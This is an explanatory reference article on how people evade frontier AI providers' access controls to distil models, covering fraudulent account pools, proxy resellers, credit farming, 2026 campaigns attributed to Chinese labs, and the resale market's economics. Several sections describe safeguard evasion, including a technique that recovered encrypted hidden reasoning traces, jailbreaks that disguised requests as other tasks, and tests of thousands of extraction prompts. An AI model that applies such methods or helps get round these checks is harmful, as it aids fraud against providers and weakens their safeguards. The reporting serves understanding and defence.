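# Fraudulent accounts and deceptive access to frontier AI models

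## How access to frontier models is controlled, and why people evade it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Companies that develop these models and sell access to them are called providers. Examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Providers run their best models on their own or partners' servers, so customers can send requests and receive responses without getting a copy of the model. Providers count use in exchanges, each made up of one request and its response.

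A provider that sells access to a model, rather than copies of it, can decide who may use it, where, and for what purpose. For example, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic serves customers in China, and both forbid customers to train competing models on the responses. Many people evade such rules with fraudulent accounts, meaning accounts opened or held under a false identity, location, payment method or purpose. Some do this to collect training data for rival models. OpenAI has called attention to that practice since early 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic and the US government publicly accused Chinese companies of doing so on an industrial scale.

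### From sign-up to output

AI companies restrict who can use their APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software sends requests to a model and receives outputs. The first control is geographical. OpenAI supports its API only in the countries on a published list. According to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, anyone who uses the service from elsewhere, or offers it to others there, may be blocked. Anthropic also restricts access by ownership. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars firms that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the firms operate, so a Singapore company with a Chinese parent is barred.

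Location rules also block some people they are not meant to stop. OpenAI warns in a later version of its page that customers with legitimate accounts may have trouble logging in while they travel and may still see the error after they return.

The developer next supplies contact details and a means of payment. OpenAI blocks customers whose payment method comes from outside its supported countries. It also requires a phone check for an account's first API key, the secret string that identifies which account a request comes from, and it refuses internet phone numbers. Providers ask for proof of identity later, if at all. The check in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, but Anthropic asks for it only in some cases, such as for access to certain capabilities or as part of a routine integrity check. Under OpenAI's *API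 Organization Verification*, a customer may have to produce business records, an ID or both before using particular models or features, and one person can verify only one account or organisation. A customer who fails keeps whatever access they already had, so an unverified account can still be used for OpenAI's other models and features.

By this point the developer has also accepted a contract. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 prohibits reselling an account, sharing logins, trading API keys, and structuring use to avoid usage limits. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also forbid unapproved resale and require customers to cooperate when Anthropic wants to verify their identity. These terms give the provider grounds to cut off an account, though they don't stop people who are willing to lie. OpenAI reserves the right to cut off accounts without notice when necessary.

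A rate limit caps how many requests, or how much text, an account can send in a given period. An operator who wants to send more has to open more accounts, which largely explains why large-scale evasion involves so many of them. In the largest campaign in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day across more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which a busy legitimate application could easily send.

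A content classifier, usually a smaller model, then scores each request or response for signs of prohibited use. Anthropic has built classifiers specifically to detect attempts to extract a model's abilities. When it is confident that requests belong to such a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. Anthropic also has Claude return a summary of its reasoning trace, the working that models often write out before they answer, because the full trace would help someone train a rival model.

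A classifier that reads one exchange at a time will miss abuse that is visible only across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that a request for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, and the pattern appears only when variants of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. To find that pattern, providers need logs of requests and metadata such as network address, timing and payment method. Their promises to customers limit how they use these logs. OpenAI's agreement lets it use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but it must normally delete that content within thirty days of the contract's end, unless the content breaks the rules.

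The last control is the ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to the page's January edition. These counts include bans for any reason, from under-age use to sign-up from an unsupported location, so the nearly eightfold rise is weak evidence of growth in fraud. It could equally reflect better detection or a larger user base. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. Most banned users never appealed, which is consistent with operators abandoning disposable accounts but also with ordinary people giving up.

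### The routes in

The developer in this example dealt with the provider directly, but many users reach the model through other companies. The provider tends to know less about the user with each company in between.

- A chat subscription gives a person the model through a website or an app. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid automated extraction of outputs and Anthropic's forbid scraping, so a subscriber who has software send thousands of requests is normally in breach already.
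- Direct API access suits software. The provider holds the account, the payment details and the logs.
- Cloud platforms, such as those of Amazon and Google, sell models alongside their other computing services. The buyer's account is with the cloud company. Provider's terms can still apply: Anthropic (2024) bound customers on Google's platform to the same ban on training competing models.
- An aggregator is a lawful service that offers many providers' models through one interface. Its customers may never open an account with any of the providers.
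- Products built on a model, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service bot, pass their users' requests to the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow this and hold the company behind the product responsible for activity under its account.

A proxy reseller looks like an aggregator to customers but has no permission to resell access. It passes their requests to a model through accounts it controls, many of them fraudulent. People in China often call such a service a transfer station.

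### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The stronger model, the teacher, answers a set of questions. The developer then trains a weaker model, the student, on the questions and answers so that it becomes more likely to give the teacher's answer to each question. Only text passes from the teacher to the student. In another version, the student writes the answers, the teacher grades them, and the developer uses the grades as the reward in further training.

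A November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes a small case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had the cheaper GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Once they had an answer from o1, they could reuse it as often as they liked. The method can preserve selected skills in a model that costs less to run, but Reuters notes that it cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for computing power.

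According to Anthropic, frontier laboratories also routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Under a "Permitted Exception" in its agreement, OpenAI lets customers use outputs to fine-tune models within OpenAI's own services, and to build classifiers and similar sorting tools that they do not distribute or sell. A bank could have a large OpenAI model answer ten thousand customer queries, then fine-tune a small OpenAI model on the answers. The bank would pay less, and OpenAI would keep it as a customer because the small model runs on OpenAI's service. A competitor that trained its own model on the same answers would gain the skill and might eventually take the customer. According to ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI’s content*, a person close to OpenAI made this distinction during the first dispute over the Chinese developer DeepSeek, saying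 that the problem begins when someone takes the outputs off the platform to create their own model.

Both companies' contracts give customers ownership of the outputs but restrict how customers may use them, so the prohibition comes from the contract, not from who owns the text.

Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities into another model without permission. The term comes from the providers, and the definition has no numerical threshold. The Shanghai project would probably fall outside the definition, since the researchers used a few thousand answers and published what they did. OpenAI might still object to the project under the ban on competing models.

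### Stolen weights and jailbreaks

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. An intruder who copied them from a provider's servers could run the model on other machines, where the provider's rate limits, logs and bans would not apply. A developer who distils the model gets only an imitation, and needs continued access to the original while collecting its answers. Account controls can therefore interrupt distillation, but they cannot stop someone from using weights that have already been copied.

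Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model does something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic reports that some operators got Claude to disclose its hidden reasoning by presenting the request as a different task. A person could try that from an account registered with their real details.

Deceptive access may not involve tricking the model. Anthropic describes a China-based studio that accessed Claude through resellers and used it to run invented personas on more than 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion chatbot. The studio deceived Anthropic about who was using Claude and why, and this was not apparent from any single exchange. Several of the distillation campaigns in Anthropic's September 2026 report combined false accounts with attempts to trick the model.

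### Who evades the controls

Many people who evade the rules simply want to use the product. ChatGPT is unavailable in China, and RTÉ reports that some users there reach it or Claude through a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Chinese firms also use a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore to get around controls and acquire US technology, according to The Decoder, citing the Financial Times. Such a subsidiary may be a real company with an office and a valid local bank card, so it would pass a check on location alone. This is why Anthropic began to consider ownership.

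Others evade the controls to get a lower price. A reseller that pays with stolen cards or opens accounts through schemes that offer free credits has low costs and can undercut the provider. Anthropic says that people most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and that it has strengthened verification for all three.

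Developers of rival models want hundreds of thousands or millions of exchanges, concentrated on skills such as coding, software tool use and step-by-step reasoning. A Chinese laboratory using an account in its own name would immediately run into the regional rule and the ban on competing models, and would soon reach the account's rate limit.

Criminals evade access controls to use models under someone else's name. In one case from Anthropic's September report, intruders stole a company's API key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who started with the account records would first have found the company whose key was stolen.

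All these groups can end up using the same accounts. Anthropic found one proxy network that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. A ban aimed at a laboratory can also cut off a student who was using the same account for help with an essay.

### Why providers object, and the reply

Anthropic's first objection is about safety. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with biological weapons, and Anthropic argues that an illicitly distilled model is unlikely to keep those safeguards. This is plausible, since a model trained on another model's answers about coding would have few refusals in its training data, though its developer could add its own safeguards. Citing its own research, Anthropic also says that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected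 exchanges contain little on either subject, but it gives no measurements with this claim.

The second objection concerns export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic supports the restrictions and says that distillation gives Chinese laboratories part of the advantage the controls are meant to protect. It argues that fast Chinese progress does not prove the controls have failed, because much of that progress came from American models and because distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

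Companies also have an ordinary commercial motive for evading these controls, because distilling a competitor's model lets them acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. Commercial interests matter when weighing the public evidence about these campaigns, since much of it comes from companies that compete with the accused.

According to Reuters, Chinese officials meeting with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July 2026 gave the standard defense of distillation, that it is a normal development technique. They said they were open to acting where conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. They are right about the technique, which Reuters says is not illegal and which the providers use themselves. But the complaint about stolen cards, false names and broken contracts would stand even if the operators had never trained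 a model.

Cases without obvious fraud are harder to judge because they depend on how much training data a customer may collect. Chinese developers also seem unsure of the limit. According to one person familiar with the discussions, they have asked Beijing's industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins.

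## The reported campaigns, 2024 to 2026

Almost everything the public knows about these campaigns comes from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the US government, and each uses its own method of counting. OpenAI first accused DeepSeek in early 2025. The first figures followed in February 2026, and by November US officials and providers had between them accused eight Chinese companies by name.

### February 2026

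On February 12 OpenAI released a memo to the US House Select Committee on China. According to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had continued taking outputs from ChatGPT over the previous year while it prepared a major new model. DeepSeek employees had allegedly got around OpenAI's restrictions through third-party routers, services that forward requests to a model. NDTV reports that OpenAI drew on an internal review of accounts associated with those employees. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, quotes a passage from the memo in which OpenAI also alleged that the employees had written code to access American models. Such code would let a few people collect answers in bulk.

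Google reported attacks on its Gemini models at about the same time. Its Threat Intelligence Group had disrupted attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning that involved more than 100,000 prompts, according to The Hacker News (2026). The prompts all came from a single campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, which cites NBC News. Google also noted a rise in such attacks in the last quarter of 2025, but it named no company, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. It referred only to companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge, so its figure isn't evidence against any particular Chinese developer.

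Anthropic published the first breakdown by company on February 23. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It did not break down the accounts by company, except to say that Moonshot used hundreds of them. It also gave no dates for the campaigns, so readers cannot tell whether MiniMax collected data faster than Moonshot or just for longer.

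DeepSeek had drawn most of the attention until then, yet it accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. That is still a large number for training, about thirty times the number of o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers used to train their model. DeepSeek also asked for kinds of output that are especially useful to a developer. It had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against set criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in further training (reinforcement learning). It also had Claude replace politically sensitive questions with ones that would be safe under Chinese censorship, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

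Moonshot and MiniMax focused on coding and on agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps using software tools. Moonshot also wanted data on operating a computer and interpreting images, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that someone was managing the collection day by day.

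All three companies reached Claude through proxy resellers, whose networks spread requests across Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic does not say how many of those are among the 24,000. The network also served unrelated customers, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much any one company collected.

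### April to July 2026

In April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also made this accusation in a memo. He alleged that coordinated campaigns from China had used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. His figure may well include the accounts Anthropic had reported two months earlier.

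*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of the "largest known distillation attack" against Anthropic's models. In a letter, Anthropic alleged that the campaign generated 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts in the 45 days from April 22 to June 5. That is over 70% more exchanges than Anthropic attributed in February to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined.

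In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to develop its Kimi K3. Moonshot had allegedly built an internal platform that could switch between several access methods to avoid detection, according to Aviatrix, a security company that summarises CyberScoop's reporting. That same month, Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

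### September 2026

The US government published its most detailed account on September 8. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of running such campaigns. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations the next day, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. On September 10, Anthropic published its own report on seven companies, which left out StepFun and added Xiaomi and SenseTime.

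The agencies' advisory goes further back than the providers' disclosures and covers the models of four American companies: Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies write that DeepSeek's campaign had begun by late 2024 and that Moonshot's began in mid-2025. They write that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Alibaba and MiniMax followed in late 2025. StepFun collected data for its Step 4 model between late 2025 and early 2026, and by mid-2026 Zhipu had taken billions of tokens (the words and word fragments in which models process text) from GPT-5.5. The agencies estimate that the six companies together took billions of tokens across "millions" of exchanges.

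Some of the agencies' dates conflict. They write that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, before that period ended, and the list of models DeepSeek allegedly used includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after it ended. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or the collection may have lasted longer than they state. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published. Moonshot could have run it without an account, so its inclusion is not evidence that an access control failed.

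The advisory covers a broader range of access routes than anything the providers had published. Besides transfer stations, the agencies describe direct API accounts, cloud platforms, and aggregators that automatically obscure information about the user. They also report that companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers, which saved money. A provider that monitored only its API would miss these shared subscriptions. When one route failed, automated systems moved requests to another.

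Anthropic's September report has narrower coverage but far more figures. Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges that took place between May and July 2026. Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer and turned the results into training examples for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The requests covered agentic tasks, software engineering and kernel development (writing the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip). Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary engineering assistant to help build its internal systems for developing models.

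Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts, and moved to the second after Anthropic banned the first. The first pool held nearly 5,000 accounts. Their operators used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that seemed to come from private homes, which could get past checks on contact details, payment and location. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

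For DeepSeek, Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, about eighty times its entire February figure. Some of the increase may reflect Anthropic's improved detection, and the rates can't be compared because the February figure has no dates. DeepSeek was also now silently forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot, to which Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July, was doing the same. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

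Zhipu generated over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days of June and July, and rotated through 273 accounts in one ten-day stretch. It used most of its requests in that stretch to have Claude clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. A large part of the total was therefore processing work, and Zhipu may have obtained far fewer distinct traces. Zhipu also wanted cyber skills for its GLM 5.3 model. It tried Fable first, then turned to an older Claude model and to another American provider's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

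Xiaomi's campaign had the smallest total in the September report, at over 400,000 exchanges through more than 1,500 accounts in 20 days of March and April. Xiaomi took conversations and coding sessions from users of its own MiMo models and replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to attract developers whose sessions it could use, because most of the traffic began just as the trial was ending. The timing is consistent with this, but companies also extend free trials to win customers.

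Anthropic gave no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from services that people used to reach Claude. Cases like this are hard to count because a provider can log an exchange but has no record of how many times someone later sells the transcript. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. It infers that the purpose was to collect training data, partly because the service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own.

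Anthropic said that all the attacks it found targeted models anyone could sign up to use, and that it had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

On September 30, OpenAI described a campaign against its models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said the operators were after protected reasoning, its term for the reasoning trace it withholds from users. The activity began at a low level on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI logged 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that matched an extraction pattern. It had shut the campaign down by July 28.

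Press accounts differ on what a second figure, 15,000 users, represents. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that the number of suspicious users had climbed to 15,000 by July 28. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that further investigation found related activity across a cluster of more than 15,000 users. If The Tribune is right, the 4,000 are probably part of the 15,000, and the difference between the two figures does not show that the number of users grew over a few days. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot but said it did not know whether all the operators belonged to a single group, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of the 15,000 users were connected to Moonshot.

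The control protecting the reasoning trace failed. OpenAI encrypts the trace and gives it to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request, so OpenAI does not have to store it. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got a model in another to reproduce it in plain text, without breaking the encryption. Anthropic had reported much the same weakness three weeks earlier and said that both Moonshot and DeepSeek had exploited it against Claude.

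Tom's Hardware reports independent evidence of the weakness. In early July, outside security researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and recovered hidden reasoning by passing it to a weaker model from the same provider. The same attacks no longer worked after the providers acknowledged the researchers' report. The research supports the two companies' accounts of how the extraction worked, but does not show who did it.

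### October and November 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, claimed on "early evidence" that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Reuters reported in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, carried by The Straits Times, that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation and that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted had fallen by 90 to 99%. That percentage cannot simply be applied to Anthropic's September totals, which count exchanges, because a laboratory could send as many requests as before while getting far less reasoning back.

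Later in October, The Information reported, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Some of these people said the restrictions on Claude had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that no public technical evidence supports the claim and that none of the three companies had confirmed it.

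OpenAI gave its most recent figures on November 20, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company had detected several campaigns during the year and was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, at a pace that rose considerably over the summer. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, OpenAI attributed some of the attempts to DeepSeek and some to people linked to Moonshot. Adding up the weekly numbers would overstate how many people were involved, because an operator who loses one account can open another the next week.

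### Comparing the figures

The table lists the main disclosures in order of publication. Dashes mark gaps.

| Reporter | Accused | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Capability sought | Stated access route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's memo, February 2026, as described by FDD | DeepSeek | Previous year | — | — | — | Third-party routers and other methods |
| Google, February 2026, as described by The Hacker News | No company named | — | — | Over 100,000 prompts | Gemini's reasoning | — |
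| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | — | Part of about 24,000 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers | Proxy resellers |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | — | Hundreds, part of the same 24,000 | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, computer use, vision | Proxy resellers, several account types |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | — | Part of the same 24,000 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Proxy resellers |
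| White House, April 2026, as quoted by ASIS International | China, no company named | — | Tens of thousands | — | — | Proxy accounts |
| Anthropic's letter, June 2026 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Nearly 25,000 | 28.8 million | — | — |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Zhipu | Since at least late 2024 | — | "Millions" | Reasoning, coding, agentic work, maths and others | APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators, proxy resellers, shared subscriptions |
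| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, agentic work, software and kernel development | Fraudulent accounts, some shared with other companies |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces | Proxy network |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | — | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces | Partly through accounts that Alibaba also used |
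| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 in one ten-day period | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, data cleaning, cyber skills | Rotating fraudulent accounts |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | Coding and conversation data | Proxy resellers |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | SenseTime | — | — | — | Transcripts for distillation | Purchase from data vendors |
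| Anthropic, September 2026 | MiniMax | — | — | — | Transcripts for distillation | Its own proxy service |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People associated with Moonshot, for a core cluster | July 1 to 28, 2026 | Over 4,000 users at the peak, over 15,000 in the wider cluster | 16,000 attempts on July 24 and 25 | Hidden reasoning | Fraudulent accounts, some through third-party providers |
| Anthropic, October 2026, as reported in The Straits Times | Zhipu, as an example | — | Tens of thousands banned | — | Reasoning traces | Proxy networks |
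| OpenAI, November 2026, as reported by Asianet Newsable and OKDIARIO | DeepSeek and people linked to Moonshot, for some attempts | 2026 | Thousands to tens of thousands a week | — | Hidden reasoning | — |

The two counts for Alibaba are the clearest example of why these columns can't be summed reliably. Anthropic's June letter covers April 22 to June 5 and its September report covers May to July, so both include the five weeks from May 1 to June 5. Adding the counts would give about 180 million exchanges but include those weeks twice. If Anthropic attributed traffic to Alibaba the same way both times, the true total from late April to July is between 151 million and 180 million.

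The September count of exchanges is also much higher than the June count. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter took place in May and early June, more than 120 million would remain for the eight weeks after June 5. That is over 2 million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day in the June letter. Alibaba may have stepped up its campaign, which would fit the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day that Anthropic reported. Anthropic may also have later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The account figure, however, is lower in September, at nearly 5,000 for the first pool compared with nearly 25,000 in June. The second pool might account for the difference, but Anthropic does not give its size and has not publicly reconciled the two sets of figures.

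The exchange totals in the September report are safer to add than the account totals, because several companies sent requests through the same accounts. If Anthropic assigned each exchange to only one company, the exchanges total about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for roughly four-fifths of them. A company with a higher total did not necessarily have more exchanges per day. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges over three months average about 250,000 a day, while DeepSeek's 12.1 million over two weeks average more than 860,000. Anthropic does not explain how it chose the periods. If it picked DeepSeek's busiest two weeks, the daily average would overstate the company's usual activity.

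Figures from different sources overlap too. The agencies' "millions" of exchanges include traffic to Claude, some of which Anthropic had probably already counted. "Millions" is also imprecise, since Anthropic alone attributes over 151 million exchanges to one company in three months.

OpenAI's figure of 16,000 requests is not directly comparable with Anthropic's September totals, which are all far larger. OpenAI counted only requests that matched one extraction pattern over two days, and described them as attempts that were "not necessarily successful", whereas Anthropic counted all the traffic it attributed to a company, including data cleaning and forwarded customer requests. Failed attempts can still be useful. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning, and Claude rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then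 used the few techniques that had worked in a larger campaign.

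## The market that resells access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so people there who want it often buy from a reseller. Zilan Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, profiled this trade for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. She argues that laboratories use one part of a much larger market, and that Anthropic and the White House were wrong to describe proxy accounts as something a few laboratories had set up to copy American models. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists also buy access openly through shopping sites and messaging apps, sometimes at a tenth of the official price.

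Qian relied on informal conversations and desk research, so her profile is more useful for understanding how the trade works than for judging its size, which she does not estimate. She notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. Some of that use is probably Chinese traffic routed through Singapore, but Singapore is also a rich country with many software firms.

### Who does what

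Customers direct their software to the reseller's server instead of the provider's and pay in yuan through an ordinary Chinese payment app. Because the server is outside China and uses the reseller's accounts, the provider sees the reseller's network address and account details, and customers don't need a foreign bank card or a virtual private network.

The reseller depends on suppliers its customers never meet. The table lists the roles Qian describes and the provider control each one undermines.

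| Role | Contribution | Control it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Account supplier | Accounts opened in bulk or acquired from other people | Bans and limits on each account |
| Phone and identity supplier | Foreign phone numbers, forged documents, or real people who complete a check | Phone and identity verification |
| Payment supplier | Cards and billing from outside China | Rules on where a payment method comes from |
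| Proxy reseller | A server, a pool of accounts and a way to take customers' money | Location checks and rate limits |
| Retail seller | Small packages of access bought wholesale | None directly, but it finds the customers |

Some technically skilled suppliers also study the provider's software to find out when its detection has changed.

An earlier article, ChinaTalk's *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, describes the retail market in 2025. One set of listings offered Claude at 27 different prices, depending on subscription length and type of access. An official Claude Pro account cost 199 yuan a month (about $27), more than the $20 Anthropic charged. The only discounts were on access that passed through someone else's system, such as a 65 yuan account on a mirror site, where buyers use Claude through the seller's own pages.

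Resellers can offer more stable access as well as low prices. According to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, transfer stations cater to start-ups and other professional users who want that stability. A customer with only one account loses access if the provider bans it, but a reseller with a large pool can move the customer's requests to another account.

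Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole resale chain. When a provider bans a reseller's accounts, the account suppliers and customers remain, and a new proxy can be running within hours. Alibaba moved quickly to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first, which fits this pattern. A ban costs the operator roughly the price of replacement accounts plus any business it loses in the meantime.

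Chinese law may favour many small sellers over a few large ones that a provider could single out. AI services in China must register with the authorities and pass a security assessment, so transfer stations are illegal there too. Most small ones go unpunished, according to Qian, but the risk of punishment rises as the business grows.

### Why the price is so low

Resellers usually charge about one yuan for tokens that the provider sells for a dollar. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of about 86%, within the 70 to 90% range that Qian reports. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found discounts in the same range on underground forums, where buyers paid in cryptocurrency. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against account fraud and so has an interest in the problem looking serious.

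Free credits explain part of the discount. Providers and cloud platforms give credits to new customers, and resellers collect them by opening large numbers of accounts. Qian mentions a $5 sign-up credit from Anthropic. Kirk describes a reseller that hoarded $100 credits from a cloud platform. A configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Another reseller claimed to rely on credits for start-ups, which go up to $100,000 at Anthropic and $350,000 at Google. One fake start-up that obtained Anthropic's maximum would get as much credit as 20,000 ordinary sign-ups, so a provider has good reason to check start-up applicants far more carefully than people opening basic accounts.

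Resellers also exploit subscriptions. A $200 monthly plan includes an allowance that would cost far more at the per-token price, and a reseller can split one plan among several customers. The provider can afford the flat price partly because many subscribers leave much of their allowance unused, but a shared plan may use nearly all of its allowance. Resellers also buy other people's unused allowances and use discounts meant for companies or students.

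Some access costs almost nothing because somebody else pays. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists stolen cards, payments the buyer later disputes, and companies' unprotected support chatbots, which resellers can use to reach the underlying model. Lenhard relied mainly on one Chinese forum thread. Qian says the share of accounts that comes from card fraud is difficult to verify.

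The reseller can also deliver less than it advertises. It may answer with a cheaper model, since the customer sees only text and a model name, or it may overstate how many tokens the customer used. Providers cache the results of processing text and give a large discount when the same account sends that text again soon afterward. Even an honest reseller loses this discount if it keeps switching accounts, and its customers then pay full price for the repeated text. They therefore save less on a finished piece of work than the price per token would lead them to expect.

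The last source of income is the customers' logs. Every prompt and response passes through the reseller's server, so the reseller can keep copies. Logs from coding assistants are especially valuable because they show a model working through real engineering problems, often up to a result that the customer accepted. Several Chinese developers have said that cheap access only brings in customers and the profit comes from the logs. Qian called systematic log sales unverified at the time she wrote.

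Selling logs of customers' exchanges could make a loss-making reseller profitable. In the following invented example, only the retail price comes from the reported market. A customer pays $14 for tokens with a list price of $100. The reseller obtained those tokens for $20 through credits and shared subscriptions, and spends $2 replacing banned accounts. The tokens covered 1,000 exchanges, and a data vendor buys 500 of them at 2 cents each. The reseller loses $8 on the tokens but earns $10 from the logs, leaving a $2 profit.

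| Illustrative sum | Resale only | Resale and log sales |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's payment | $14 | $14 |
| Data vendor's payment | $0 | $10 |
| Cost of tokens | −$20 | −$20 |
| Cost of replacing accounts | −$2 | −$2 |
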